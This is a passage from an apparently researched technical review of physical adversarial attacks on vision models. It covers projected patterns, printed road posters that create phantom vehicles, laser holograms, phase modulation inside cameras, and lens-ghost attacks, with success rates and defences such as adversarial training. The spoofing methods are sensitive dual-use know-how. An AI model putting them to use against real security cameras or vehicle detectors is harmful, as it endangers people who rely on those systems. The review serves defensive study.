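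CAPAA was also much weaker against classifiers it was not designed for. Its success rate on four of them ranged from 29.29 to 58.21 per cent, only 2 to 4 percentage points above SPAA's. These results support the claim that one pattern can fool several classifiers the attacker already has, which is narrower than the "classifier-agnostic" in CAPAA's name implies.

### VIPA and several viewpoints

Han, Deng and Huang (2026) address the second problem, a change of camera position, in *VIPA*. They replaced PCNet, which simulates a single viewpoint, with a three-dimensional model of the scene made of many small, flat, partly transparent patches, each with its own position, orientation, colour and roughness. The model learns from photographs taken at 18 viewpoints to predict how the object will look from any angle under any projected pattern.

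The search starts from plain grey. In each of 30 rounds, the algorithm simulates all 18 views and checks them with the classifiers Inception v3, ViT and ConvNeXt v2. If the pattern does not fool the classifiers strongly enough, or is still faint enough to allow a further change, the algorithm makes it more deceptive. Otherwise, it makes the pattern fainter.

The researchers then projected the finished patterns onto objects in five real setups and photographed each setup from 20 new viewpoints. With three classifiers and three limits on visibility, this gave 900 trials for each kind of attack:

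| Method | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.33% | 7.22% |
| CAPAA | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA, separate pattern for each classifier | 67.11% | 21.78% |
| VIPA, one pattern for all three | 74.89% | 32.00% |

In a further test on three new setups, they varied the number of viewpoints used in the search:

| Viewpoints in the search | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
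|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% |

More viewpoints clearly helped, but the patterns also became slightly more visible, which may explain a small part of the gain. The 18-viewpoint method scored 90.93 per cent here but 74.89 per cent in the main test, so the choice of objects affects the score about as much as adding several viewpoints.

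The main results tables for CAPAA and VIPA lack a row for the same viewpoints under plain grey light. Classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary photographs taken from odd angles, and the success rates in the first column include such mistakes. The rates for one chosen label are less affected by this problem, since a classifier is unlikely to pick that label by accident. They also depend on how closely the real object resembles the one named by the label. VIPA could make an envelope pass for a file in some views, but none of the methods could make a teddy bear pass for sunscreen.

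The attack also needs a still object, so a person walking past a street camera would be a far harder target. *VIPA* states that even a slight movement can misalign the pattern and force the attacker to start again. Preparing one scene took about 15 minutes of training and 30 to 45 minutes of further computation. Dark surfaces and plants with dense leaves caused failures. In the one setup for which the paper lists distances, the test cameras were only 63 to 75 centimetres away.

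These results are only indirect evidence about false alarms. The classifiers in these tests must assign every image to one of 1,000 everyday categories, which include no general category for people. A detector can report nothing, so an attacker who wants it to report a person on a blank wall has to raise the confidence score of a "person" box above the detector's threshold. VIPA has not been tried on that task.

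### How visible the patterns are

Both papers describe their patterns as stealthy, but they measure this by applying formulas to photographs, not by asking people. One measure, ΔE, estimates how different two colours look, and a value of about 1 is often taken as the smallest difference people can see when the colours are side by side. VIPA's patterns averaged about 1.6 and CAPAA's about 3, although the two studies used different scenes.

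An average can hide an area where the change is easy to see. If a fifth of the picture changes by a ΔE of 6 and the rest by 0.5, the average is still 1.6. *VIPA* also gives the largest change at any pixel as about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, but another of its measures implies a typical change of about 2.55 levels. Both can be true only if nearly every pixel changed by the same amount, so the "largest" change is probably an average as well.

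Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that their own attack could not be unnoticeable, because the pattern has to be strong enough to survive the losses between projector and camera. Later methods are evidently fainter, but without a test on people, it remains unknown whether a passer-by would overlook them.

### Printed patterns that create a vehicle

Images printed for roads are the strongest evidence that computed patterns can make models detect objects that aren't there. These images don't need darkness or have to share a surface with a real sign or toy.

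*PHANTOM*, the simulator study of stretched road images, is on the border between a phantom and a computed pattern. Its images come from photographs of real vehicles, so they look like vehicles to a person at the right viewpoint. The computation mainly selects the viewing distance and the apparent width and height that are most likely to deceive a detector. For a camera at height H and distance d, an illusion of width w and height h needs a drawing with

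length = d × h / (H − h)

far width = w × H / (H − h)

With the camera 1.5 metres up and 7 metres away, an illusion 1.8 metres wide and 1 metre tall needs a drawing 14 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at its far end, which is wider than a typical traffic lane. An illusion 1.4 metres tall, about the height of a small car, would need a drawing 98 metres long. The study suggests that other road users would take such a drawing for an ordinary road marking, which is hard to believe.

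The researchers selected the images using an old detector, YOLOv2, and tested them on four others. The headline success rate of over 90 per cent is for the best distances. Averaged from 3 to 9 metres, success was 71 per cent against Faster R-CNN, 54 against SSD, 52 against YOLOv5 and 27 against RetinaNet. Simulated rain reduced the average for the most vulnerable conditions from 71 to 56 per cent. The study did not test a printed image on a real road.

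Wang and colleagues' posters, called AdvRoad, are much smaller, at 2 by 4 metres. They target 3D detectors, which estimate an object's position in metres as well as its class. One network generates posters while a second is trained to distinguish them from about 2,000 photographs of road surfaces. The first network learns to make posters that look like road but cause the detector to report a vehicle. A second stage then adjusts each poster to a particular scene.

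The researchers digitally inserted posters into photographs of real streets, 7 to 10 metres ahead of or behind the car. They counted a success when the detector reported a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The comparison includes AdvPoster, an earlier computed poster with vivid colours, and an ordinary vehicle photograph laid flat on the road.

| Detector | No poster | Photograph of a vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvPoster |
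|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 83.9% |

This table directly compares a recognisable picture with a computed pattern. Using the photograph required no knowledge of the detector, yet it produced a false vehicle in up to 45.1 per cent of trials. The computed posters succeeded more often against every detector, but making them look like road lowered their success rate by 28 to 54 percentage points.

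These rates are probably higher than a real attack would achieve, for two reasons. The researchers counted any false vehicle detected with a confidence above 0.1, while the example settings for Frigate, the security-camera software, require a median confidence of 0.7. They also adapted each poster to its scene with full access to the detector. Without this adaptation, the success rate against the first detector in the table fell from 62.6 to 23.4 per cent.

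For the physical test, they trained a detector for their own camera, computed a poster against it and printed the poster on cheap banner fabric:

| Condition | False vehicle reported |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 49.4% (170 of 344) |
| Partly covered | 43.8% (92 of 210) |
| Wrinkled | 40.2% (103 of 256) |
| Shade | 28.3% (78 of 276) |
| Indoors | 19.5% (57 of 292) |

So the poster was most effective in sunlight, where a projector is weakest. Covering part of it made little difference, which suggests the deceptive information is spread over the whole surface. The trials are probably video frames, many of them nearly identical, so the percentages are less certain than the number of trials would suggest. Wang and colleagues did not test the poster at night or in rain and expect it to perform poorly in those conditions. For future work, they suggest projecting the pattern at night, which would combine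 the two lines of research.

### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. In one line:

minimise over θ the average of: max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training image and y for its correct labels. The inner step searches for the permitted change δ that causes the largest loss L. The outer step then adjusts θ to reduce that loss.

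*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to object detectors. It puts a visible patch on some of the objects in each training image and adds faint noise, limited to 4 brightness levels out of 255, to the whole image. The algorithm divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive. A detector trained with patches alone scored 35.4 against one printed patch, slightly below the 37.3 of an untreated detector.

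The researchers tested the full method against a printed patch, AdvPatch, and two patterns for clothing that hides its wearer, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how accurately Faster R-CNN still found people. Every test was an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker knew the defence and computed the pattern to defeat it.

| Attack | No defence | Best of ten defences without adversarial training | Best earlier adversarial training | PBCAT |
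|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 37.3 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| AdvTexture | 0.2 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| AdvCaT | 0.3 | 5.8 | 39.6 | 56.4 |

Some of the ten other defences search for suspicious patches and mask them, and some smooth unusual activations inside the model. Adaptive attacks using the clothing patterns defeated all ten. With two of them, the detector performed worse against AdvPatch than it did with no defence. The detector trained with PBCAT kept much of its accuracy under attack, and its score on ordinary photographs fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. The benefit varied with the detector. DN-DETR, a newer design, scored only 16.8 against AdvTexture after the same training.

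All three attacks hide people, and Li and colleagues did not test patterns that make a detector report people who aren't there. Their visible patches appear only on real objects, so the detector learns to find a person despite a strong pattern but doesn't learn to ignore such a pattern on an empty wall. The faint noise also covers the background and may help a little. To prevent false detections of people, a developer would need to add strong patterns to empty areas during training and label those areas as background.

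Wang and colleagues similarly trained the detectors for two more rounds on images containing their road posters. The detectors then reported a vehicle for AdvPoster in less than 2 per cent of trials, but for AdvRoad in about 20 per cent. AdvPoster is a single fixed image, so its result mainly shows that a detector can learn to reject a poster it was trained on. An attacker could compute a new poster to fool the retrained detector.

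Adversarial training also helped against light projected on stop signs. At 120 lux, it reduced the attack's success against one sign classifier from 99.96 to 20.23 per cent, and against the other from 100 to 0.06 per cent. At 300 lux, the attack's success against the first classifier fell only from 56.51 to 48.18 per cent. Lovisotto and colleagues note that they did not test an adaptive attacker, so a projection computed against the retrained classifiers might succeed more often.

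They also tested SentiNet, a defence that looks for a small region responsible for the model's decision and checks whether that region causes the same error when pasted into other pictures. This is a sensible way to find a sticker, but a projection can cover the whole sign. The projections evaded SentiNet in at least 93 per cent of the frames tested.

### Several cameras, several models and better light

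Projected patterns computed for one camera position often failed from another, which made a second camera seem a good defence. VIPA has weakened that defence by including many positions in the search for a pattern. But the published success rates are averages over single views, and a security system could require two cameras to agree at the same moment. If the cameras' errors were independent, a pattern with the 32 per cent success rate for one chosen label would deceive both about 10 per cent of the time (0.32 × 0.32). The real figure would probably be higher, since both cameras see the same pattern.

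Two cameras should remain more useful against a stretched drawing like those in *PHANTOM*, because a camera at the side of the road would record it as a long smear.

Using several models protects a system most when the attacker does not know which ones they are. In dim light, a projection computed for YOLOv3 also hid a stop sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4 per cent of frames, but at 300 lux it did so in only 3.6 per cent. Road posters computed for BEVFormer succeeded against one BEVDet model in as few as 2.4 per cent of trials, barely more than with no poster. CAPAA and VIPA show that an attacker who has copies of all the models can target them together. Even then, the models may give different wrong labels, and a system could treat that disagreement as a warning.

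Adding light is a simpler defence against projected patterns. Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest lighting important objects so strongly that parts of them nearly saturate the camera, or constantly shining a fixed pattern on them, though they tested neither idea. The results for stop signs support using more light, since raising the ambient light from 120 to 600 lux reduced Mask R-CNN's failures from 97.1 to 0.4 per cent. The earlier method of subtracting images taken with and without a lamp would also remove a steady projected pattern. Measuring height is more useful against a printed poster on the road.

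## Laser holograms and the limits on their size

An ordinary projector darkens parts of a picture by blocking light. A diffraction hologram redirects the light, so it can concentrate a laser beam on a few spots or form an image at a chosen depth. In 2025, researchers at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) reported using holograms to make image classifiers mislabel what a real camera recorded. Showing a free-standing, life-size person is much harder, because a moving hologram 1.8 metres square would need about 3 trillion pixels and a 4K light modulator has about 8 million.

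### How phase gives an image depth

Light is a wave, and its phase is the stage it has reached in its cycle of peaks and troughs. A camera sensor does not record phase, but the phase across a beam determines where the light goes next. Light from a single point travels slightly farther to the edge of a flat plate than to its centre. If the point is a distance z behind the plate, the extra distance to a spot r from the centre is

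extra path ≈ r² / (2z)

Light from a point 1 metre behind the centre of the plate travels 0.5 micrometres further to a spot 1 millimetre from the centre than to the centre itself. That is 94 per cent of one wavelength of green laser light (532 nanometres). For a point 2 metres behind the plate, the difference is half as large. A device that delays a parallel laser beam by the right amount at each spot sends out the same light as a real point at that depth, and a camera has to focus at that depth to record it sharply.

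A hologram of an object combines the delays for many points. In *Video-rate wavefront capture and replay via single-shot reference-free measurement*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded the light from a three-dimensional scene, including its phase, and replayed it at about 28 frames a second. They report refocusing at different depths within the scene. The depth of a true hologram is therefore in the light itself, whereas a picture on a screen only suggests depth through shading and perspective.

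### From a target picture to a phase pattern

Engineers usually control phase with a spatial light modulator, a small panel of liquid-crystal pixels that each delay light by up to about one wavelength. Longer delays are unnecessary because a wave repeats every wavelength.

The target picture specifies the brightness of each point in the image, but the modulator needs phases. The Gerchberg–Saxton algorithm finds them by calculating back and forth between the modulator and the image:

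1. Start with the laser beam's known amplitude (the height of the wave) and a random phase at each pixel of the modulator.
2. Calculate the light that would reach the image, using a Fourier transform, which adds up the contributions of all the pixels in each direction.
3. Keep the phases from this calculation, but replace the amplitudes with the square root of the target picture's brightness.
4. Calculate backwards to find the light that would have to leave the modulator.
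5. Keep these phases, restore the laser beam's amplitude and return to step 2.

In one line, each round replaces the phases φ with

φ_new = arg F⁻¹[ √I × exp(i × arg F[A × exp(iφ)]) ]

Here A is the beam's amplitude, I is the target brightness, F is the Fourier transform and "arg" gives the phase of a wave. *A 160°×160° Dynamic Holographic Meta-Projector* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used 50 rounds of a modified version of this procedure to project a dragon. Adding the delays from the previous formula moves the finished image to another depth.

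A common fault is the twin image, an unwanted copy of the picture on the opposite side of the beam's centre. If a device changes only the brightness of the laser light, or offers only two phases half a cycle apart, the twin is as bright as the picture itself. A modulator with finer control of the phase can suppress the twin, but errors leave a fainter copy. In a Penn State student poster, *Using Fourier Optics to Perform Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Marcinkevage (2024) calls such copies "ghost beams" and attributes them to the algorithm. Imperfect phase control is at least as likely a cause, since the algorithm can in principle produce a picture without a twin.

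Laser light also causes speckle, a pattern of bright and dark grains formed where waves reinforce or cancel each other. Without correction, the variation between grains is about as large as the average brightness. Averaging N independent speckle patterns divides the variation by √N, so halving it takes four patterns. Sakamoto, Yamanoi and Kang (2026), in *Research and Development of High-Efficiency Compressed Transmission Technologies for Holographic Communication*, reduced speckle by about 30 per cent with a light source that had a wider range of wavelengths. Vibrating the optical fibre that carried the light reduced speckle by 43 per cent but blurred the image somewhat.

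Speckle could also help reveal that an image is a hologram. If a display hides speckle by showing several patterns in quick succession, a camera with a short exposure may record only one of them. The camera's image would then be grainier than what a person sees.

### The Penn State experiments

*Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* (2025), which the optics society SPIE published in September, combines two methods. The Wavelength-Specific Map Attack (WSMA) chooses where to add laser light. It extends an earlier digital method that looks for the pixels with the most influence on a classifier. If Fₜ is the score of the wrong label that the attacker wants and xᵢ is the value of one pixel, brightening that pixel helps when

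∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ > 0 and the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other labels j is below 0

The change raises the score of the wanted label and lowers the combined score of the other labels. Changing only the most useful pixels gives a sparse pattern. A laser restricts the choice further, because a green laser mainly raises the green values and cannot lower any color value. WSMA therefore takes the laser's wavelength into account.

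Neural Beam Fooling (NBF) uses the Gerchberg–Saxton algorithm to calculate the phases that a spatial light modulator needs to project the pattern. It also uses a filter to suppress the twin image, which would otherwise put light where the attacker did not intend it.

Holograms suit sparse patterns of spots. If the spots cover 1 per cent of the area, an ordinary projector blocks 99 per cent of its light. An ideal hologram sends all the light to the spots, making them 100 times brighter for the same source. Real modulators lose some of this advantage, but the extra brightness could help in daylight, which washes out ordinary projections.

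The paper's abstract reports that the projected patterns made classifiers give wrong labels chosen by the attacker to images from real cameras, and that the attack worked "under varying conditions". It gives no success rate, number of objects, classifier names, distances or light levels. It mentions no comparison with randomly placed spots of the same brightness, which would show how much the calculated positions matter. The abstract is evidence that the attack can work, but not of how often it works or whether it would work in daylight.

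Marcinkevage's poster describes an earlier stage of this Penn State research, which the US Navy's research office partly funded. The system first projects reference points to map positions in the laser pattern to positions in the camera image. It then uses full knowledge of the classifier to search for spots that will fool it, and calculates the hologram. In simulation, the spots changed a classifier's label for a tench, a freshwater fish, to "bullfrog". The physical system did not yet work as intended because of the ghost beams.

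Both projects concern classifiers, and neither reports making an object detector find a person in an empty scene.

### Phase changes inside a camera

The Penn State system adds light to the scene, whereas Kim, Kim and Song (2021), in *Light Lies*, placed a modulator between the camera's lens and sensor to change the phase of light from the object. They first simulated the attack on 1,000 photographs, and the accuracy of three classifiers fell from 84–90 per cent to 26–33 per cent. Random phase changes that distorted the images about as much had almost no effect on accuracy.

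The researchers then built the system and placed ten objects, such as a ruler and a paintbrush, a little over a metre from the lens. Two classifiers each recognised all ten objects without the attack and none with it. When the researchers used the modulator to imitate ordinary lens faults, such as poor focus, one classifier still recognised all ten objects and the other recognised nine. This comparison rules out general blur as the cause, so the result is convincing despite the small number of objects.

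However, the attacker needs control of a modulator that is already in the camera. Some microscopes and other scientific instruments contain one, but ordinary security cameras do not. The method also cannot create a figure on a blank wall. In the researchers' model,

recorded image = image of the scene ⊗ blur pattern

where ⊗ means that the blur pattern spreads the light from every point. The modulator changes only this blur pattern, and a blurred blank wall is still a blank wall.

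A follow-up, *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (2025), describes an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores, not its internal parameters. The attack's average success rate ranged from 32 to 63 per cent, depending on the size, shape, number and strength of the phase changes.

### Why a life-size figure needs trillions of pixels

The finest pattern a modulator can show repeats every two pixels, which limits how far it can bend light. For pixels a distance p apart and light of wavelength λ, the full viewing angle θ satisfies

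sin(θ / 2) = λ / (2p)

With green light and pixels 1 micrometre apart, the angle is about 31 degrees. In *High-performance parallel computing for next-generation holographic imaging* (2018), Sugie, Akamatsu and colleagues give a similar figure of 30 degrees, which they consider practical for everyday use. The modulator in *Gaussian Wave Splatting for Computer-Generated Holography* (2025) has pixels 8 micrometres apart, which reduces the angle to 3.8 degrees.

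A hologram 1.8 metres square with pixels 1 micrometre apart has 1.8 million pixels along each side, or 3.24 trillion in total. Displaying that many pixels would take about 390,000 4K modulators. Sakamoto and colleagues put the data rate of a 4K hologram at 6 gigabits a second, so the larger hologram would need about 2.3 million gigabits a second without compression.

A hologram of a standing person would need to be only 60 centimetres wide, which would reduce the number of pixels to 1.1 trillion. If its perspective changed only when the viewer moved sideways, 2,000 rows of pixels might be enough, which would reduce the total to 1.2 billion. But each row would still need 600,000 pixels, spaced 1 micrometre apart.

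A lens can enlarge a small hologram, but it narrows the viewing angle in proportion. If a lens enlarged a hologram with 16,000 pixels on each side to a height of 1.8 metres, the pixels would appear 0.11 millimetres apart and the viewing angle would be 0.27 degrees. At a distance of 20 metres, the image would be visible only within a zone about 9 centimetres wide. That is wide enough for a single camera at a known position, but an ordinary picture could deceive the same camera and would not need a lens as large as a person.

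### The largest holographic displays

In *Enabling a 16K high-resolution large-sized holographic display system*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a hologram on a single commercial liquid-crystal panel. A chip from Swave has more pixels, and the company first showed it operating in public at the CES 2026 trade show, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Swave Photonics at CES*. Older systems reached higher pixel totals by combining equipment. One display, described in an SPIE publication, used 24 modulators side by side to produce an image measuring 10 inches (25 centimetres) diagonally.

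| Hologram | Number of pixels | A life-size hologram would need |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' projector, 2025 | 4 million | 810,000 times as many |
| One 4K modulator | 8.3 million | 390,000 times as many |
| Wu and colleagues' panel, 2026 | 94 million | 34,000 times as many |
| Swave's chip, 2026 | 256 million | 13,000 times as many |
| 24 modulators side by side | 378 million | 8,600 times as many |

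Even these numbers somewhat overstate what the systems can do. Wu and colleagues' system fills its panel by copying and extending an eighth of the usual data, so it probably controls closer to 12 million independent values. Swave's pixels are less than 0.3 micrometres apart, which gives a viewing angle of 160 degrees in blue light, but all 256 million would fit in a square about 5 millimetres wide.

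Li and colleagues also reached an angle of about 160 degrees by adding a fixed surface of microscopic pillars that bend light strongly. This produced an image 9.5 centimetres wide on a screen 8 millimetres away. The moving picture still depends on the modulator's 4 million pixels.

Still holograms are further ahead than moving ones. Higashida, Miura and colleagues etched one 6 centimetres square with a viewing angle of 53 degrees, which implies about 10 billion pixels for green light (*Patterning for High Étendue Surface-relief Binary Computer-generated Hologram*). Another SPIE abstract mentions computed holograms of up to 24 billion pixels, but it covers both still and moving images without specifying which kind reached that number. Photographic plates can record equally fine detail without separate pixels, and holographers have used them for portraits for decades. A still hologram of a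 person is therefore much more practical than a moving one, although it needs a plate and suitable lighting.

### What "holographic spoofing" can mean today

Many displays sold as holograms do not use diffraction, and some just reflect a picture in glass. Microwaves & RF's *Human-Scale Hololuminescent Display Targets Digital Signage* (2026) describes an 86-inch display from the company Looking Glass that shows life-size people with an apparent depth of 24 inches (61 centimetres). Digital Signage Today's *Looking Glass debuts 43-inch Hololuminescent Display* (December 2026) describes a smaller model that switches between flat pictures and a "hologram" mode.

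The 86-inch display has 4K resolution, so its pixels are about half a millimetre apart. At that spacing, diffraction would give a viewing angle of only 0.06 degrees, so the apparent depth must come from another technique. Such a display could still cause a false alarm without holography, because a camera would record a bright, person-sized phantom on the screen.

"Holographic spoofing" can currently mean using a hologram to project a computed pattern onto a real surface, as researchers at Penn State did, or showing a person on a display that is loosely called a hologram. A moving, life-size image of a person made by diffraction is not yet a practical threat.

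A true hologram could deceive a stereo camera if both lenses were inside its viewing zone, because the shift between the two views would match the depth of the image rather than the depth of the plate. With a viewing angle of 3.8 degrees, the zone is 13 centimetres wide at a distance of 2 metres, just enough for lenses 10 centimetres apart. Sakamoto and colleagues' display covers 32 degrees by tracking a viewer's eyes and redirecting the light towards them, which may not work for a pair of cameras. Speckle could also interfere with the depth measurement, because its grains look different from each lens. None of these display studies reports a test with a stereo camera.

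Lidar should be much harder to deceive because it measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. The pulses would reflect from the plate or from a solid object behind the image, so lidar would measure the distance to that surface. The modulator cannot delay a pulse enough to imitate a more distant object. It can delay light by at most about one wavelength, or roughly 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), whereas an object 1 metre farther away delays the echo by 6.7 nanoseconds, over three million times as long.

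## Light aimed into a camera lens

Most of the false images described so far appeared on a surface or display in the camera's view, but a projector can also shine light straight into the lens. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used reflections inside a lens to form small patterns in the camera's image. Classifiers mistook some of these patterns for road signs and mislabelled some real signs. The attack worked best within a few metres and failed in midday sun. In a test on an indoor security camera, the researchers made a classifier miss objects associated with people but did not create a false intruder.

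### Why a projector cannot simply overlay a picture

A lens focuses light from each point in a scene onto a different place on the sensor, so a projector aimed at the camera appears as a bright spot at the projector's position, whatever picture it is sending. To cover a stop sign with that light, an attacker would have to put the projector in front of the sign, blocking the camera's view of it.

Man and colleagues prove that placing an extra lens in front of the camera can shrink the gap between a sign and a light source beside it, but cannot close it. The lens magnifies the sign, the source and the gap by the same factor.

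The attack relies instead on lens ghosts, faint patches that appear when light reflects between the glass surfaces of a lens before reaching the sensor. Sasian (2019), in *Ghost image analysis*, gives the number of paths with two reflections through a lens with k surfaces:

number of ghosts = k × (k − 1) / 2

A lens with six separate elements has 12 surfaces, and each of the 66 pairs of surfaces can produce a ghost. Most ghosts are too faint to notice. An uncoated glass surface reflects about 4 per cent of the light that strikes it head-on, so two reflections leave 0.16 per cent. If a coating cuts each reflection to 0.5 per cent, only 0.0025 per cent remains, though a strong lamp can still produce a visible ghost.

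A ghost usually appears away from its light source. The researchers moved a flashlight in front of a camera and found that each ghost stayed on the line through the flashlight and the centre of the image, at a distance from the centre proportional to the flashlight's. An attacker can therefore stand to one side, sometimes outside the picture, and still place the ghost on a chosen object.

An ordinary lamp makes a single-coloured ghost in the shape of the lens's aperture, which is often a polygon. A projector can send different colours to different parts of the lens, so its ghost can contain a coarse picture.

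### How automatic exposure helps the attacker

A ghost can only add light to the image, but the camera's automatic exposure darkens everything else. When a projector shines into the lens, the camera shortens the exposure or narrows the aperture to compensate. The researchers modelled the result as

dimming factor = ambient light / (ambient light + projector light)

recorded image = dimming factor × (scene + ghost)

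With the paper's indoor values of 300 lux of ambient light and 400 lux from the projector, the scene drops to 43 per cent of its normal brightness. Doubling the projector's light reduces the scene to 27 per cent of normal. The ghost becomes about 27 per cent brighter, because its light doubles while the dimming factor falls by less than half.

### How quickly the pattern loses detail

The projected picture spreads out on its way to the camera, and only a tiny part of it enters the ghost. In words, the paper's formula is

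projector pixels in the ghost = all projector pixels × lens area that feeds the ghost / area of the projected picture at the camera

The projected picture's area grows with the square of distance, and the number of usable pixels falls in inverse proportion to that area. The main camera's lens had an area of 1.56 square millimetres. At 1 metre the picture measured 5 by 3.75 centimetres, which gives a calculated 654 usable pixels, or a square of about 26 by 26.

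The researchers say they used this formula to choose the patterns for their tests, but the patterns do not match the formula. The table also shows how often the attack worked when the researchers knew the type of camera but not the classifier.

| Distance | Pixels a side, from the formula | Pixels a side, as tested | False sign created | Real sign changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 26 | 32 | 41% | 33% |
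| 2 m | 13 | 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 9 | 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 6 | 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 5 | 2 | 10% | 0% |

Between 1 and 5 metres, the formula reduces the total number of pixels 25-fold, but the tested patterns shrink 256-fold, from 1,024 pixels to 4. The paper does not explain the difference, though the researchers may have found it convenient to halve the grid at each step. If the formula is right, an attacker could have used a finer pattern at 4 or 5 metres, so the tests may understate how well the attack works at long range. They do not show how much a finer pattern would have helped, because the light also weakens with distance.

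### Creating a road sign

For the tests in the table, the researchers shrank a picture of the desired sign and projected it into the lens. They then cropped the ghost out of the camera's image and gave it to a classifier that had to choose one of eight American road signs. A classifier that ignored the projection and always gave the same answer would match the desired sign one time in eight, or 12.5 per cent, so the results at 4 and 5 metres are no evidence that the attack worked there. The 41 per cent at 1 metre is well above chance.

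When the researchers added the same shrunken pictures to images digitally, 98 per cent succeeded at the 1-metre resolution. Much of the loss at short range therefore came from colour shifts, blur and noise in the real light path.

They did much better when they also knew the classifier's internal parameters. They used a model of the light path to predict the camera's image, then searched for a pattern that would

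minimise: pattern strength + c × (highest score of any other sign − score of the desired sign)

The constant c sets the weight of a wrong answer relative to the light required, and the scores are averages over simulated images with random noise. In simulation, this method created the desired sign every time, even with four coloured blocks. With the real projector, it succeeded every time at 1 metre and somewhat less often farther away.

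Four blocks with three colour values each contain only 12 numbers, too few to draw a sign that a person would recognise. At that resolution, the attack resembles the computed patterns that other researchers projected onto objects. It also benefited from a weak target, because the researchers had trained the classifier on only about 510 images. They simulated the attack on Inception v3, which has 1,000 possible labels. The simulated attack nearly always produced the intended label with patterns of at least 15 pixels a side, but success fell sharply at 10 or fewer. By the formula, their equipment could produce 15 pixels a side only at distances up to about 1.7 metres.

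The attack's success also depends on the lens. On a second camera with a simpler lens, patterns computed for the known classifier created the desired sign in 75 per cent of trials at 1 metre and 12.5 per cent at 4 metres, the rate expected by chance. The researchers had not adjusted their model to this camera and could not switch on its automatic exposure, so a better-prepared attacker might have succeeded more often.

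In a real system, an object detector would first have to find the ghost, and none of these rates include that step. The paper includes one image in which the detector YOLOv3 finds a projected stop sign, but the researchers don't report how often detection succeeds.

### Noon, dusk and night

Outdoors, the researchers again knew the classifier and tried to make it mistake a real stop sign for another sign. The camera was on the bonnet of a car, about 4 metres from a projector at the kerb.

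| Time | Ambient light | Sign changed, overall | Stop changed to yield, added lane or pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 lux | 0% | 0% |
| Dusk | 4,000 lux | 51% | 100% |
| Night | 30 lux, plus headlights | 42.9% | 100% |

The overall figure for night, 43 per cent, equals three sevenths, and the classifier had seven labels besides "stop". One would expect this figure if the three changes in the last column always worked and the other four never did, so it probably does not mean that each attempt had a 43 per cent chance. On the same reading, the other four would have worked about 14 per cent of the time at dusk.

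Man and colleagues estimate that for complete success, the projector should deliver about a third more light to the camera than the surroundings do, or 53,000 lux at noon. Their projector's listed maximum is 1,200 lux at 1 metre, which would fall to about 75 lux at 4 metres. This explains the failure at noon, but by the same rule the attack should also have failed at dusk, when it needed 5,300 lux. Either the outdoor projector delivered far more light than the listed value suggests, or the rule is too strict. The researchers argue that stronger projectors and longer lenses could overcome sunlight, but they did not test this.

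### The Ring indoor camera

The test most relevant to surveillance used a Ring indoor security camera. Man and colleagues assumed that the camera would raise an alarm if Inception v3 recognised an intruder, and they tried to make the classifier mistake the intruder for something harmless. Inception v3 has no label for people in general, so they represented intruders with five items that people wear: a fur coat, sunglasses, a sarong, a sweatshirt and a poncho.

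The researchers displayed six photographs of these items on a monitor in front of the camera. For each photograph, they computed ten patterns of 3 × 3 blocks, the finest resolution that this camera's ghost could hold at 1 metre. Every pattern changed the classifier's label, to such things as a geyser, a jellyfish and a table lamp.

In the imagined alarm system, this attack would suppress an alarm rather than trigger a false one. The Ring camera supplied only the images, and the researchers chose the classifier, so the test doesn't show how well Ring's own software would resist the attack. The ghost also has to cover the object almost completely, which is easier with a photograph on a monitor than with a moving person.

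Any wrong label counted as a success, which makes the 100 per cent success rate less impressive. In the researchers' simulations with the same classifier, a ghost of one plain colour changed the label half the time, and a 2 × 2 pattern did so 80 per cent of the time. Glare and dimming may therefore explain much of the result. A comparison with plain light at the same brightness would have shown how much the computed patterns added.

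To cause a false intruder alarm, an attacker would have to make the model output the specific label "person". Even in simulation, making Inception v3 output a chosen label became hard when the pattern was only 10×10 pixels, so a 3×3 pattern seems unlikely to work. A detector with a "person" class might respond differently, but the study did not test one on the Ring camera. The test showed that a home security camera's lens can produce ghosts that carry a coarse pattern, at least from a metre away.

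### False pedestrians in thermal cameras

Thermal cameras provide better evidence that a lens ghost can make a detector report a person. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed a heat source with a human outline 1 to 2 metres from a thermal camera made for vehicles. The ghost kept the human outline, which the researchers attribute to the camera's circular aperture and special lens material. It appeared exactly opposite the source, at the same distance from the centre of the image.

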